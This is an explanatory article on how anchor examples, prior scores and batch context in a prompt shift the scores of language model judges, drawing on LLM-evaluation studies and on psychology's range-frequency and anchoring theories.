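# How Examples in the Prompt Shift the Scores That Language Model Judges Give

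## What are anchor examples, and what counts as a context effect on a judge's score?

A language model judge is a language model prompted to assess the quality of an answer, usually one that another model wrote. Developers use these judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and they often put example answers in the judge's prompt to show what the scores mean. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describe using a judge to score a financial advice assistant. When they added a single example of a 4-point answer to the prompt, the scores of other, unrelated answers changed, even though those answers were the same as before. The team gives this as its reason for running controlled experiments on scoring prompts, so it is an anecdote rather than a measurement, but it is a clear example of a context effect.

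### The parts of a scoring prompt

A scoring prompt with examples usually has the four parts below. The wording is invented, and shorter than most.

| Part | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Task | Rate the answer from 1 to 10 for how well it explains the matter to a twelve-year-old. Give a short reason, then the number. |
| Rubric | 1–3: wrong. 4–6: partly right, with gaps. 7–8: right but hard to follow. 9–10: right and clear. |
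| Anchor example | Question: Why is the sky blue? Answer: Because it reflects the sea. Score: 2. |
| Answer to rate | Question: Why does the moon have phases? Answer: As it goes round the Earth, we see more or less of its sunlit half. |

An anchor example is an extra answer in the judge's prompt, with or without a score, alongside the answer to be rated. Anchor examples are optional. The standard rating prompt of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for testing judges, contains only a task, a list of qualities to consider (such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth) and the answer to be rated, with no examples. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, added one, consisting of a question from the same category, an answer to it and a score out of 10. The score came from a judge model that had rated the example once beforehand, not from a human.

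Designers sometimes add examples to change how the judge spreads its scores. *MM-OPERA* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended association for models that handle images, uses several rating examples on a scale from 0 to 4, arguing that a single example leaves the scores too repetitive.

### Three ways of asking for a verdict

An absolute rating, which many papers call pointwise scoring, is a score for one answer on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, the judge decides which of two answers is better. A judge can also rate several items in one prompt, returning a separate verdict for each.

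Benchmarks use all of these. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, note that MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, averages absolute ratings, while AlpacaEval reports how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed baseline. The baseline's answer is a reference opponent. Many papers call it an anchor too, but the judge compares every answer with it directly and does not use it to learn what a 4 or a 9 looks like. A single benchmark can also come in more than one form. Lail and Markham rate the four candidate answers to each RewardBench 2 question in separate calls and pick the one with the highest score. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a version in which the judge receives all four at once and picks the best.

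Outside benchmarks, companies use judges to test whether a new version of a product is ready for release and to monitor systems already in use. Release tests often need absolute ratings because someone has to set a pass mark. In training, the judge's output can become the reward for the policy, the model being trained. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) writes the simplest arrangement as r(x, y) = LM(x, y), where the number the judge returns for answer y to instruction x is used directly as the reward. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as central to preference collection and alignment, and associates absolute rating with reward modelling, rubric-based grading and educational feedback.

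People rate several items in one prompt mostly to save money, because every separate request repeats the same instructions. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, cite a study of text annotation in which batching 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Grant review also involves judging many items together, and Li and Ding had their judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in one shared context.

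### Four kinds of context

Context here means everything in the prompt except the task, the rubric and the answer to rate. Four kinds of context matter, and they give the judge different information.

Scored anchor examples are answers to other questions, each paired with a score. In principle, they give the judge information about how the scale is used, but not about the answer being rated.

A scored reference answer responds to the same question as the answer being judged. The prompt that Li and colleagues adapted for their experiments includes one with the full mark of 5. Such an answer shows the judge both what a good reply contains and what a 5 looks like. If adding a reference answer changes a score, the reason may simply be that the judge can better tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

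A prior score is a number that the prompt presents as an earlier rating of the same answer the judge is now scoring. Prior scores appear in systems that revise an answer several times and leave the old rating in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, imitated this with a short block of metadata. One line gave the attempt number and labelled the answer a revision, and the next gave a prior score drawn at random from 0 to just under 4 on a scale of 0 to 5. The block did not include a second answer for comparison.

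When a judge rates a batch, the context for each answer includes the other items, with or without earlier verdicts. A model writing its verdict on the twelfth item of 25, for example, has the other 24 texts and its own eleven earlier verdicts in context. Xie and Alanwar edit the texts and the verdicts separately to see which influences the judge.

Research on human raters gives a good reason to separate the effect of an earlier text from the effect of its verdict. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, asked students to rate the attractiveness of 80 faces, each shown twice, from 1 to 8. For the 25 students in the analysis, a rating tended to rise with the previous rating (a standardised coefficient of 0.21) and fall with the previous face's attractiveness, as judged beforehand by other raters (−0.11). Because an attractive face usually gets a high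 rating, the two effects partly cancel, and a study that recorded only whether the previous face was attractive would understate both. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports similarly opposed effects in language models. The recorded outcomes of past cases pulled new decisions toward them in four of seven models, while the facts of those cases pushed the other way. A scored anchor example contains both a text and a score, so it could have both effects.

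### Context effect, assimilation and contrast

A context effect is a change in the rating of the same answer, under the same rubric, that other material in the prompt causes. Write J(x, R, C) for the average score that a judge gives answer x under rubric R in context C. The effect of replacing context C₁ with context C₂ is then

J(x, R, C₂) − J(x, R, C₁).

If a judge gives an answer an average score of 6.0 with no examples in the prompt and 6.8 with one example added, the context effect of that example is +0.8.

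The averages are necessary because judges are noisy. Lail and Markham found that averaging eight calls raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% even with the sampling temperature at 0, which in theory makes a model return the same output every time. A difference between two single scores therefore proves little. To account for this noise, Xie and Alanwar compare the effect of a new batch with the effect of trivial edits to the prompt. In one case, a small model, Qwen3-4B, graded a student's correct answer about organisms and their range of tolerance. When the model graded the answer alone, it marked it correct with a probability of 0.97. In one random batch of 25, it marked the answer partly correct with a probability of 1.00, and the verdict stayed the same when the researchers renamed the items or reworded the instruction. In another batch, it marked the answer correct again. Xie and Alanwar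 call a grader separable if it gives an item the same verdict in every batch and at every position within the batch, which means that the other items have no context effect on the verdict.

A context effect is called assimilation when an answer's score moves toward the scores of the examples, and contrast when it moves away from them. Suppose again that an answer averages 6 with no examples, and that someone adds three strong examples with scores of 8, 9 and 9. A new average of 7 would show assimilation, and a new average of 5 would show contrast. If the examples were weak instead, the drop to 5 would be assimilation and the rise to 7 would be contrast.

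A description of a context effect must state whether the score moved toward the example's score or toward its quality. Suppose the example is a poor answer mistakenly scored 9. If the next answer's score goes up, it has assimilated to the example's score (moved toward it) and contrasted with the example's quality (moved away from it). Experiments that change the example's score and text together cannot separate these two effects.

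The terms assimilation and contrast come from social psychology, where they describe the direction of an effect, not its cause. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, call them catch-all concepts and show that the same information can produce either result. In one experiment, thinking about a German politician who had been through a scandal lowered people's trust in politicians in general but raised their trust in each particular politician they then rated. On their account, information produces assimilation when it becomes part of how a person pictures the thing being judged, and contrast when it helps set the standard or the end of the scale. An anchor example is meant to set the standard, so one might expect it to produce contrast, at least in people, though the score printed beside it could well have the opposite effect.

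### Shifts, stretches and gaps

The effect on one answer's score is not enough to tell how the scores of a set of answers change. The table shows three possible changes to the scores of three answers, A, B and C.

| Answer | No examples | Shift of all scores | Stretched scale | Changed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

A shift adds the same amount to every score, while a stretch multiplies the distances between scores, here by 1.5. Both fit the formula new score = a + b × old score, with a = 1 and b = 1 for the shift, and a = −3 and b = 1.5 for the stretch. No choice of a and b produces the last column, where B has moved closer to C and further from A.

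The ranking is the same in every column, but the scores differ. With a pass mark of 7, only C passes without examples, while B also passes after the shift. The stretch leaves the average at 6, so a team that monitored only the average would miss it. Range-frequency theory, which describes how people rate things against others they have seen, predicts when each kind of change should occur.

In practice these categories overlap, because scales have ends and most judges return whole numbers. If every score in the first column rises by 3 points, C stops at 10 instead of reaching 11, and the gap between B and C shrinks from 2 points to 1. Answers that start higher on the scale can end up with the same score. Such ties matter in some evaluations. Lail and Markham, for example, count any tie for first place as an error, and their GPT-5.4 judge produced ties on 20.4% of questions with one call per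 answer and no examples.

### When a shift is an error

Developers add examples to teach the judge the scale, so they hope to see some change in its scores. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* on a university computer vision exam with marks out of 35, using the average of two human graders as the standard. Gemini Flash-Lite marked 1.78 points too low on average without examples and 1.09 points too high with two worked examples per question. The average mark rose by almost 3 points and overshot the standard, but the typical size of an error fell from 3.34 points to 3.03. This shift is plainly a context effect, but it would be odd to call it simply a bias. The marks on the examples came from a stronger model, not the human graders, so the judge was partly learning another model's scale.

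In Lail and Markham's tests, a scored example raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points when the judge rated each answer once. When they averaged eight ratings, the advantage nearly disappeared (81.7% against 81.5%). Accuracy here means how often the best of four answers gets the highest score, and all four answers to a question are judged with the same example. Shifting all four scores equally cannot change the winner unless it creates or breaks ties, so a real gain must come from better separation between answers or from less noise. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that the judge's scores agreed more closely with ground-truth scores when its prompt included examples, and most closely with eight.

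Examples do not always move the average score. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) added sets of graded articles to the prompt. Each set included an article with the lowest grade, which the models had never given. The average score did not tend to fall, but the scores for each article tended to vary more.

A shift in score caused by context is calibration if the context carries information that should affect the score, and error otherwise. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that seeing earlier scores can help human raters whose judgments are noisy. The prior scores in their own study were random numbers, so any movement toward them was an error. Anchor examples in ordinary use lie between these cases: their scores are usually informative, but the developer's choice of examples may be close to arbitrary.

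That arbitrariness does little harm to comparisons as long as every answer is graded with the same examples. It becomes a problem when people compare scores given with different examples. Some grading systems vary the examples by design. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) compares fixed sets of examples with a method that retrieves the examples most similar to each answer, so two students' answers to the same question may be graded with different examples. Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, tried such retrieval in a set-up where the model guessed the grade of each example essay and then received the correct one. Very good or very bad examples often misled the model, and its grades skewed toward those of the latest essays it had received. The pattern disappeared with a fixed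 set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay, which gave the model the same range of examples for every candidate.

Judges are usually checked by how well their scores correlate with human scores, but this check misses a uniform shift, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score the same Brazilian exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1000. Their correlations with human scores all lay between .47 and .56, while their average severity differed by up to 219 points. The study compared models rather than sets of examples, but correlation would also miss a constant shift caused by examples. Sunkavalli advises users to rescore a fixed set of essays and put the scores back on a common scale before mixing results from different versions of a judge. The same precaution applies when the anchor examples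 change.

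## How does range-frequency theory explain the effect of context on ratings?

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed range-frequency theory in the 1960s to explain why people rate the same thing differently depending on what else is in the set. The same weight can feel heavy among light weights and light among heavy ones. Similarly, a dog may be big for a house pet but not for a mammal. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* uses this example and argues that ratings of moral wrongness have the same problem. The results can be absurd when different people rate different items. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, mention an experiment in which one group gave the number 9 a higher rating for size than another group gave 221. People who rated both numbers did not make this mistake.

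Parducci wanted to know whether such effects depend on the average of the set, its extremes, or the number of items of each size.

### Adaptation level

The leading theory at the time was adaptation-level theory, which Harry Helson set out in 1947. According to Helson, people combine everything relevant they have met, in the experiment and before it, into one weighted average called the adaptation level. An item at that level seems neutral, and people judge other items by how far they are above or below it. Because the average includes memories, people can bring different adaptation levels to the same task. In one study that Birnbaum and Rouvere describe, children of about 10 put middle age at 36 on average, college students at 41 and people in their seventies at 49.

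If only the average matters, two sets with the same average should produce the same overall level of ratings. Parducci tested this in an experiment published in *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968). On each trial, participants turned over one of three cards, won the amount on it and rated their satisfaction with the win from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly near the top of that range. Another group won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents per win.

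Parducci's *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment* reports a mean rating of 4.5 in the group whose wins were mostly large for their range and 3.4 in the other group. None of the 30 people in the second group averaged as high as 4.5. Helson's theory cannot easily explain this gap, because if people judge wins by their distance from the average, the good and bad feelings should cancel out in both groups.

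The two sets of wins differ in skew. A set is positively skewed when most of its items lie near the bottom of the range, with a few much higher, and negatively skewed when most lie near the top.

### The model step by step

Parducci proposed that a rating is a compromise between an item's position in the range and its rank in the set. The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the range value, R = (S − Smin)/(Smax − Smin), where S is the item's subjective value (how large or good it seems), and Smin and Smax are the lowest and highest values in the context. R is 0 for the lowest item and 1 for the highest.
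2. Find the frequency value, F = (rank − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of items in the set and the lowest item has rank 1. F also runs from 0 to 1.
3. Combine them into a judgment, J = wR + (1 − w)F, where w is the weight on the range value and lies between 0 and 1.
4. Convert the judgment to a rating by adding J times the width of the scale to the lowest category. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rating is 1 + 6J.

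The range value reflects raters' tendency to give equal parts of the scale to equal parts of the range, and the frequency value reflects their tendency to use all parts of the scale equally often. Suppose that perceived heaviness rises in proportion to grams, and that someone rates the heaviness of a 300-gram weight in two sets that both run from 100 to 500 grams.

| | Mostly light set | Mostly heavy set |
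|---|---|---|
| Weights in grams | 100, 120, 140, 160, 180, 300, 500 | 100, 300, 420, 440, 460, 480, 500 |
| Range value of 300 g | 200/400 = 0.50 | 200/400 = 0.50 |
| Frequency value of 300 g | 5/6 = 0.83 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Judgment with w = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 5 | 3 |

The 300-gram weight gets a 5 in one set and a 3 in the other, although its position in the range is the same in both. If the heaviest weight in the mostly light set were 900 grams instead of 500, the 300-gram weight would keep its rank, but its range value would fall to 0.25 and its rating to about 4.3.

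The formulas also explain the result with money. The frequency values of a whole set average 0.5 however its items are spaced (ties aside), so only the range values can move the overall mean:

mean J = 0.5 + w × (mean S − midpoint)/(Smax − Smin).

For wins of 1 to 21 cents, the midpoint is 11 and the mean is 14. With w = 0.5, the predicted mean judgment is 0.575, or about 4.5 on the seven-point scale. For wins of 7 to 27 cents, the predicted mean rating is about 3.5. Both predictions are close to the results.

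Skew therefore moves the rating of a single item and the average rating of the set in opposite directions. A negatively skewed set lowers the rating of an item in the middle of the range, because many items outrank it, but raises the average, because most items are near the top. Parducci found this pattern in published data on square sizes, numbers of dots and the pleasantness of faces. For the sweetness of lemonade, the negatively skewed set had an average rating 0.13 of the scale higher, while a drink near the middle of the range scored 0.31 of the scale lower.

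### Changing ranks and end points separately

Helson's theory also predicts a higher rating for the 300-gram weight in the mostly light set, because that set has the lower average. Telling the theories apart requires a test that separates rank from the average, and Birnbaum and Rouvere did this with salaries. They asked people to imagine learning what 22 equally good colleagues earned for the same job, and then to rate from 1 to 7 how happy they would be with each salary. The lists in both conditions ran from $40,000 to $52,000 and shared seven salaries, but the other 15 were bunched in different places. The table gives the ranks of five of the shared salaries and the ratings the formulas predict with w = 0.5.

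| Salary | Rank in list 1 | Rank in list 2 | Predicted rating, list 1 | Predicted rating, list 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $42,000 | 7 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| $44,000 | 8 | 8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| $46,000 | 9 | 14 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| $48,000 | 15 | 15 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| $50,000 | 21 | 16 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

The ratings should therefore cross twice, at $44,000 and $48,000, and they did. The differences at $42,000, $46,000 and $50,000 were all statistically significant and in the predicted direction. The result for $46,000 is especially hard to explain with Helson's theory. List 2 had a slightly higher average than list 1, so $46,000 should have seemed no better in list 2, yet people rated it higher there.

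Birnbaum and Rouvere left 104 of the 325 participants out of this analysis because of unusual response patterns, most often the same rating for every salary. They dropped 64 people from list 1 and 40 from list 2, which weakens the experiment because the groups they compared were no longer fully random. Some of those who gave every salary a 1 commented that nobody could live on so little. Others objected to working where equally deserving people earned different amounts, a reason for unhappiness that the formulas leave out.

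Their next experiment kept the ranks fixed and moved the end points. Each list had 19 salaries, including 13 between $42,000 and $50,000 that had the same ranks in every list. The lowest salary was $26,000 or $40,000, and the highest was $52,000 or $70,000. With w = 0.5, the theory predicts a rating of 4.8 for a salary of $46,000 when the list runs from $26,000 to $52,000, and 3.1 when it runs from $40,000 to $70,000. The 500 people in the main analysis gave the highest ratings in the $26,000 to $52,000 list and the lowest in the $40,000 to $70,000 list. Ratings rose most steeply with salary in the narrowest list and least steeply in the widest, as the range value predicts. But the differences between lists were smaller than predicted, perhaps because people were also thinking of salaries outside the experiment.

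These experiments show when to expect context to shift ratings, stretch them or change the gaps between them. In Helson's theory, a change in the average can shift all ratings but can't make them rise more steeply. In range-frequency theory, moving the end points while keeping the ranks fixed changes each rating by an amount that varies linearly with the item's value. If the items are evenly spaced, the new ratings are a shifted and stretched version of the old ones. Birnbaum and Rouvere state this rule for any spacing, but according to the formulas it holds exactly only when rank rises evenly with value. Their 13 shared salaries came close to this, and the ratings from the two most different lists fell near a straight line when plotted against each other. Changing the ranks while keeping the end points fixed changes the gaps between ratings, which widen where items are crowded and narrow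 where they are sparse.

### The weight on range

Estimates of w are typically about 0.5, according to a summary of studies that Birnbaum and Rouvere cite. (They attach w to the frequency value instead of the range value, which makes no difference at 0.5.) The weight varies between people. When other researchers fitted the model to individuals, most gave some weight to both values, but a few seemed to use only one.

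The design of the rating task matters as well. Parducci and Wedell (1986), in *The Category Effect with Rating Scales*, found that the effect of skew shrinks as the number of response categories increases, and grows as the number of different stimulus levels increases. They account for both findings through w. When two sets have the same end points, an item's range value is the same in both, so its judgments differ by

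(1 − w) × (F₁ − F₂),

where F₁ and F₂ are its frequency values in the two sets. If the ranks stay the same and the effect of skew shrinks, w must have risen. For the 300-gram weight in the example, the frequency values differ by 0.67, which produces a difference of 2 points on the seven-point scale when w is 0.5. If w rises to 0.8, the difference falls to 0.8 points.

A likely reason for this pattern is that people try to give identical items the same rating. For example, a set might contain five weights, with the lightest appearing on half of the trials. With two categories, a rater can use both equally often by calling the lightest weight "light" and the other four "heavy". With nine categories, equal use would mean spreading the lightest weight over four or five of them, which a rater who recognises the weight will not do. The rater then has to rely more on the weight's position in the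 range. If that half of the trials instead uses many slightly different light weights, the rater can spread them over several categories without rating identical weights differently, and skew has a larger effect.

Birnbaum and Rouvere mention an extension of the theory in which the rater aims for a distribution other than equal use of the categories. For example, a teacher may prefer to give fewer As than Bs. An item's rank still affects its rating, but it has to rank higher to earn an A than it would if the teacher used all the grades equally.

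### Does context act on each attribute or on the whole?

Many ratings combine several qualities, and context could affect them at two points. A rater might compare each quality with the same quality in the other items and then combine the results, or form an overall impression and then compare it with the other overall impressions. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, tested these possibilities by asking 160 undergraduates to rate the performance of hypothetical students from 1 to 9. Most raters saw two exam scores for each student, and the rest saw one.

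In the two-exam conditions, two imaginary classes had 40 pairs of scores in common. Another 120 students in each class made the totals positively skewed (mostly low) in one class and negatively skewed (mostly high) in the other. The classes were mirror images with the same lowest and highest totals, so the skew changed while the range stayed the same. Raters gave students with the shared scores higher ratings in the class where most totals were low.

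The skew also changed how much each exam seemed to matter. In the mostly low class, a better score on one exam raised the rating much more when the other score was poor than when it was good. The mostly high class showed the reverse. The first pattern appeared in 39 of the 52 raters in the mostly low conditions, and the reverse appeared in 37 of the 54 in the mostly high conditions.

Range-frequency theory predicts this reversal if raters add up each student's exam scores before judging them. In a class with mostly low scores, the totals are crowded at the bottom, so a few extra points move a student past many others there but past very few near the top. If raters had judged each exam separately and then combined the two judgments in a fixed way, the pattern should have had the same shape in both classes.

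Mellers and Birnbaum also estimated how much each exam score contributed to the raters' impressions before they turned those impressions into numbers. These estimates were almost identical in both classes. A model that added the two contributions and then applied range-frequency theory to the total fitted the average ratings very closely, with a multiple correlation of .998. On this account, context changes the gaps between students' ratings but not their order. A graph of average ratings can therefore mislead a researcher about how people combine information. Here, the raters seemed to be adding two scores, although their ratings looked like the result of a more complicated process.

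The result may not apply to very different qualities. In an earlier study by Mellers, people judged how unfairly universities paid their staff, given each person's salary and merit. They seemed to compare each salary with the other salaries and each merit with the other merits before weighing the two against each other, so context can act on each attribute separately when the attributes are of different kinds. Both exams also had the same distribution of scores within each class, and Mellers and Birnbaum note that context might affect each exam separately if their distributions differed.

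### Rank alone, or a summary of the set?

Decision by sampling, which Neil Stewart and colleagues proposed in 2006, keeps the frequency value and drops the range value, which amounts to setting w to 0. It assumes that people draw a sample of similar items from memory and count how many rank below the current item. They can tell which of two salaries is higher, for example, but do not use the size of the difference.

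This theory explains the double crossing in the salary experiment as well as Parducci's does, since only the ranks changed there. It explains the experiment with fixed ranks less well, because its original form predicts no effect of the end points, yet both the height and the steepness of the ratings changed. Birnbaum and Rouvere note that later versions can produce range effects when the end points are fixed, but that these versions do not specify what happens when an experimenter moves them. One of those versions also gives a reason for the frequency value, since using the categories equally often maximizes the information in each rating.

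In ensemble theory, by contrast, people remember only the mean and the two extremes. They compare an above-average salary with the mean and the maximum, and a below-average salary with the mean and the minimum. The double crossing depends on ranks, so it is evidence against this theory. The extremes also affected ratings on both sides of the mean, but the theory predicts that each should affect only ratings on its own side.

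Birnbaum and Rouvere compared six theories, and only range-frequency theory fits both experiments, partly because it is flexible. The context that matters is the set in the person's mind, which includes earlier experience and can't be observed directly. People with higher incomes rated the same salaries lower. To fit those ratings, Birnbaum and Rouvere estimated a minimum, a maximum and two shape parameters for each of four income groups. A good fit with that many free parameters is weak evidence. The experiments that set the ranks and end points in advance test the theory much better.

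The model has to be extended when the same people see several lists. In *Range-frequency models of within-subjects contextual effects*, Birnbaum and Rouvere (2025) had the same people judge salaries in different lists. The extended model treats each judgment as a compromise between the list on the current trial and the lists on other trials. It correctly predicted when people would prefer a lower salary. But participants were judging fairness as well as position in a list, so Birnbaum and Rouvere had to revise the model to include how underpaid a person was compared with other cases of underpayment.

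### The preceding item

Range-frequency theory doesn't account for the order of items in a set. If the same 20 items appear in two different orders, it predicts the same average rating for each item once the rater knows the set. In practice, order does affect ratings, as it did in the face-rating study by Huang and colleagues. In *Identification and Bisection of Temporal Durations and Tone Frequencies*, Brown, McCormack and colleagues found that both earlier tones and the overall distribution affected how people identified a tone. In a related task, more positive skew lowered the point that divided short tones from long ones, as range-frequency theory would predict. These results suggest that the theory is incomplete rather than wrong, since it predicts the effect of the distribution but not the effect of order.

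The preceding item may affect both perception and the decision. Jones, Love and Maddox separate these effects by using categories in which any stimulus can belong to any category with some probability. They measure the effect on the decision by changing the previous category while keeping the previous stimulus the same, and the effect on perception by changing the previous stimulus while keeping its category the same. A model based only on the distribution cannot make this distinction, because it treats the preceding item like any other.

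### Perception or the use of labels?

A person who calls a 300-gram weight heavy in one set and light in another may feel the weight differently, or may just be using the words differently. The formulas for R, F and J do not settle which. A change in perception could also alter comparisons between items, but a change only in how labels are used should not.

Birnbaum and Rouvere cite earlier experiments by Mellers and Birnbaum that support the label explanation. When people rated single items, their ratings depended on how the items in the set were spaced, as range-frequency theory predicts. But when people judged the differences between pairs of the same items, the spacing did not affect how the differences ranked, provided the items were all of one kind. When people compared the darkness of a dot pattern with the size of a circle, context seemed to affect each item before the comparison.

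Other evidence suggests that context can affect perceived similarity and memory as well as labels. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract on colour, people judged how similar colours were without naming any category. The perceived similarities changed when 90% of the colours, rather than half, came from one category. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* reports that the density of values in a set biases people's recall of those values, so a context effect can remain even when people are not using a rating scale.

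## How does anchoring differ, and what does each account predict for a judge?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered. It usually works in the opposite direction to the effects range-frequency theory describes. People rate a 300-gram weight as lighter among heavy weights than among light ones, but they tend to give a higher estimate after thinking about a high number. A scored anchor example contains both another item and a number, so research on people gives two conflicting predictions about its effect.

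### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe the best-known demonstration of anchoring. An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants that gave a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then moved up or down from it to reach their estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

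A weighted average gives a simple measure of its strength:

estimate = (1 − a) × U + a × A,

where U is the estimate a person would have given without the anchor, A is the anchor, and a is the weight on the anchor. Raising the anchor by 55 points raised the median by 20, so a is 20/55, or about 0.36, if both groups gave the anchor the same weight. The estimate without an anchor would then have been about 34%.

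Anchoring can also occur when nobody supplies a number. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students a few seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product written in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, and the right answer is 40,320. They proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the result, which is larger when the sequence starts with 8.

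Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 anchoring effects in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. The average effect was about 0.8 standard deviations and remained large after they allowed for publication bias. It was weaker or absent when people saw a number without having to compare anything with it, when the number referred to a different dimension from the one they were judging, and when the number was random. The first limit matters for judges because scoring prompts rarely ask whether the new answer deserves more or less than the example's score.

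### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was that people start from the anchor, adjust, and stop too early. Epley and Gilovich later described this as a loop. A person checks whether the current value is plausible, moves it a step if it isn't, and checks again. The person stops at the first plausible value, which lies on the anchor's side of the plausible range.

The adjustment explanation works best when the anchor is implausible. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, cite an earlier study in which people estimated the price of a house listed at $74,900 after seeing prices between $65,900 and $83,900. All of these prices were plausible, so people had no obvious reason to adjust, but the prices still affected their estimates.

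If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people in total. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number that was either half or double the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km higher after high anchors than after low ones. A two-minute limit cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124 but did not significantly strengthen the anchoring. The other three studies found no effect of time either.

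This evidence is limited because people with the time limit did not report feeling more hurried than the others, and anchoring largely disappeared in two of the four studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two options. Other researchers have recorded people adjusting step by step when asked to write down each step. Röseler and colleagues reject the current version of the model but still think some adjustment model is the best hope for explaining anchoring.

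A judge that writes out its reasoning could start from an example's score and argue up or down from there. If so, longer reasoning should reduce that score's influence. A judge that returns only a number doesn't produce a visible series of adjustments.

### Selective accessibility

Strack and Mussweiler proposed in 1997 that the comparison makes some facts easier to recall than others. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines a river of about that length and looks for facts that fit. Those facts are still easy to recall when the person gives an estimate, so the estimate moves toward 3,000.

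On this account, the anchor should matter less if the facts don't apply to the later question. In their first study, 32 students said whether a landmark such as the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than a given number of metres. Later estimates of height differed by 1.75 standard deviations between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups, but estimates of width differed by only 0.24. If the number had simply stuck in people's minds, it should have affected both.

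In their second study, students first considered whether the average winter temperature in the Antarctic was above or below −20°C or −50°C. Those who then estimated the Antarctic temperature moved toward the anchor, but the effect reversed for those who estimated the temperature in Hawaii, who gave lower estimates after the warmer anchor. Strack and Mussweiler suggest that people use facts about a very different object as a standard of comparison. But each condition had only eight people, so the study is a weak basis for predicting what an example about a different question will do.

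The theory has also done poorly in later tests. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments with a test that they considered a signature of the mechanism, and a fifth with another method. None of the five supported the theory, as they report in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people named an example from the target's category after the comparison. Their examples did not match the anchor, as they should have if the anchor had made matching facts easier to recall.

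Selective accessibility predicts that a prior score will pull the judge's rating strongly toward it, because that score concerns the answer the judge is about to rate. A scored answer to an unrelated question should have little effect, or should produce contrast if the two answers are very different.

### Scale distortion

Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use the numbers, not what they believe about the object. After someone has thought about a small number, larger numbers on the same scale seem even larger, so the person picks a lower number to express the same impression. For example, people give lower estimates of a giraffe's weight after estimating a raccoon's, although they may imagine a giraffe of the same size.

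Scale distortion explains why the anchor can come from a different object. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) cites an experiment in which an anchor affected estimates of a camera's price about equally whether people had compared it with the camera or with a GPS device. This result is hard to reconcile with selective accessibility, which depends on facts about the object. But the distortion should be brief, because thinking about another number on the same scale should replace it.

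Bahník tested this with 512 people and 13 objects. For each object, a device like a slot machine produced a number from 1 to 1000, and people said whether the object's size in metres was above or below it. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, so 12 other questions on the same scale came between each comparison and its estimate. Moving an object's own anchor from 1 to 1000 still raised the estimate by about 234 metres. The previous object's anchor had no clear effect (about 18 metres, with a confidence interval that included zero). Anchors can also sometimes affect judgments on another scale, which adds a further difficulty (*Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*).

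Bahník accepts that scale distortion may still explain a smaller effect, in which the estimate for one object shifts the estimate for the next. A scored anchor example closely resembles this case because its score belongs to a different answer, uses the same scale and often comes just before the answer to be rated. If judges use numbers as people do, an example scored 2 should lower the next score and an example scored 9 should raise it.

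### When people move toward the context and when they move away

*Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (Sherif, Taub and Hovland, 1958) reports an experiment that closely resembles a prompt with one scored example. Six students rated weights of 55 to 141 grams from 1 to 6. In later sessions, they lifted an anchor weight before each one, and the experimenter told them to call the anchor a 6. When the anchor weighed 141 grams, the same as the heaviest weight in the series, the ratings of the other weights rose. When it was much heavier, up to 347 grams, the ratings fell and bunched together at the low end. Smaller experiments with light anchors showed the same pattern in reverse.

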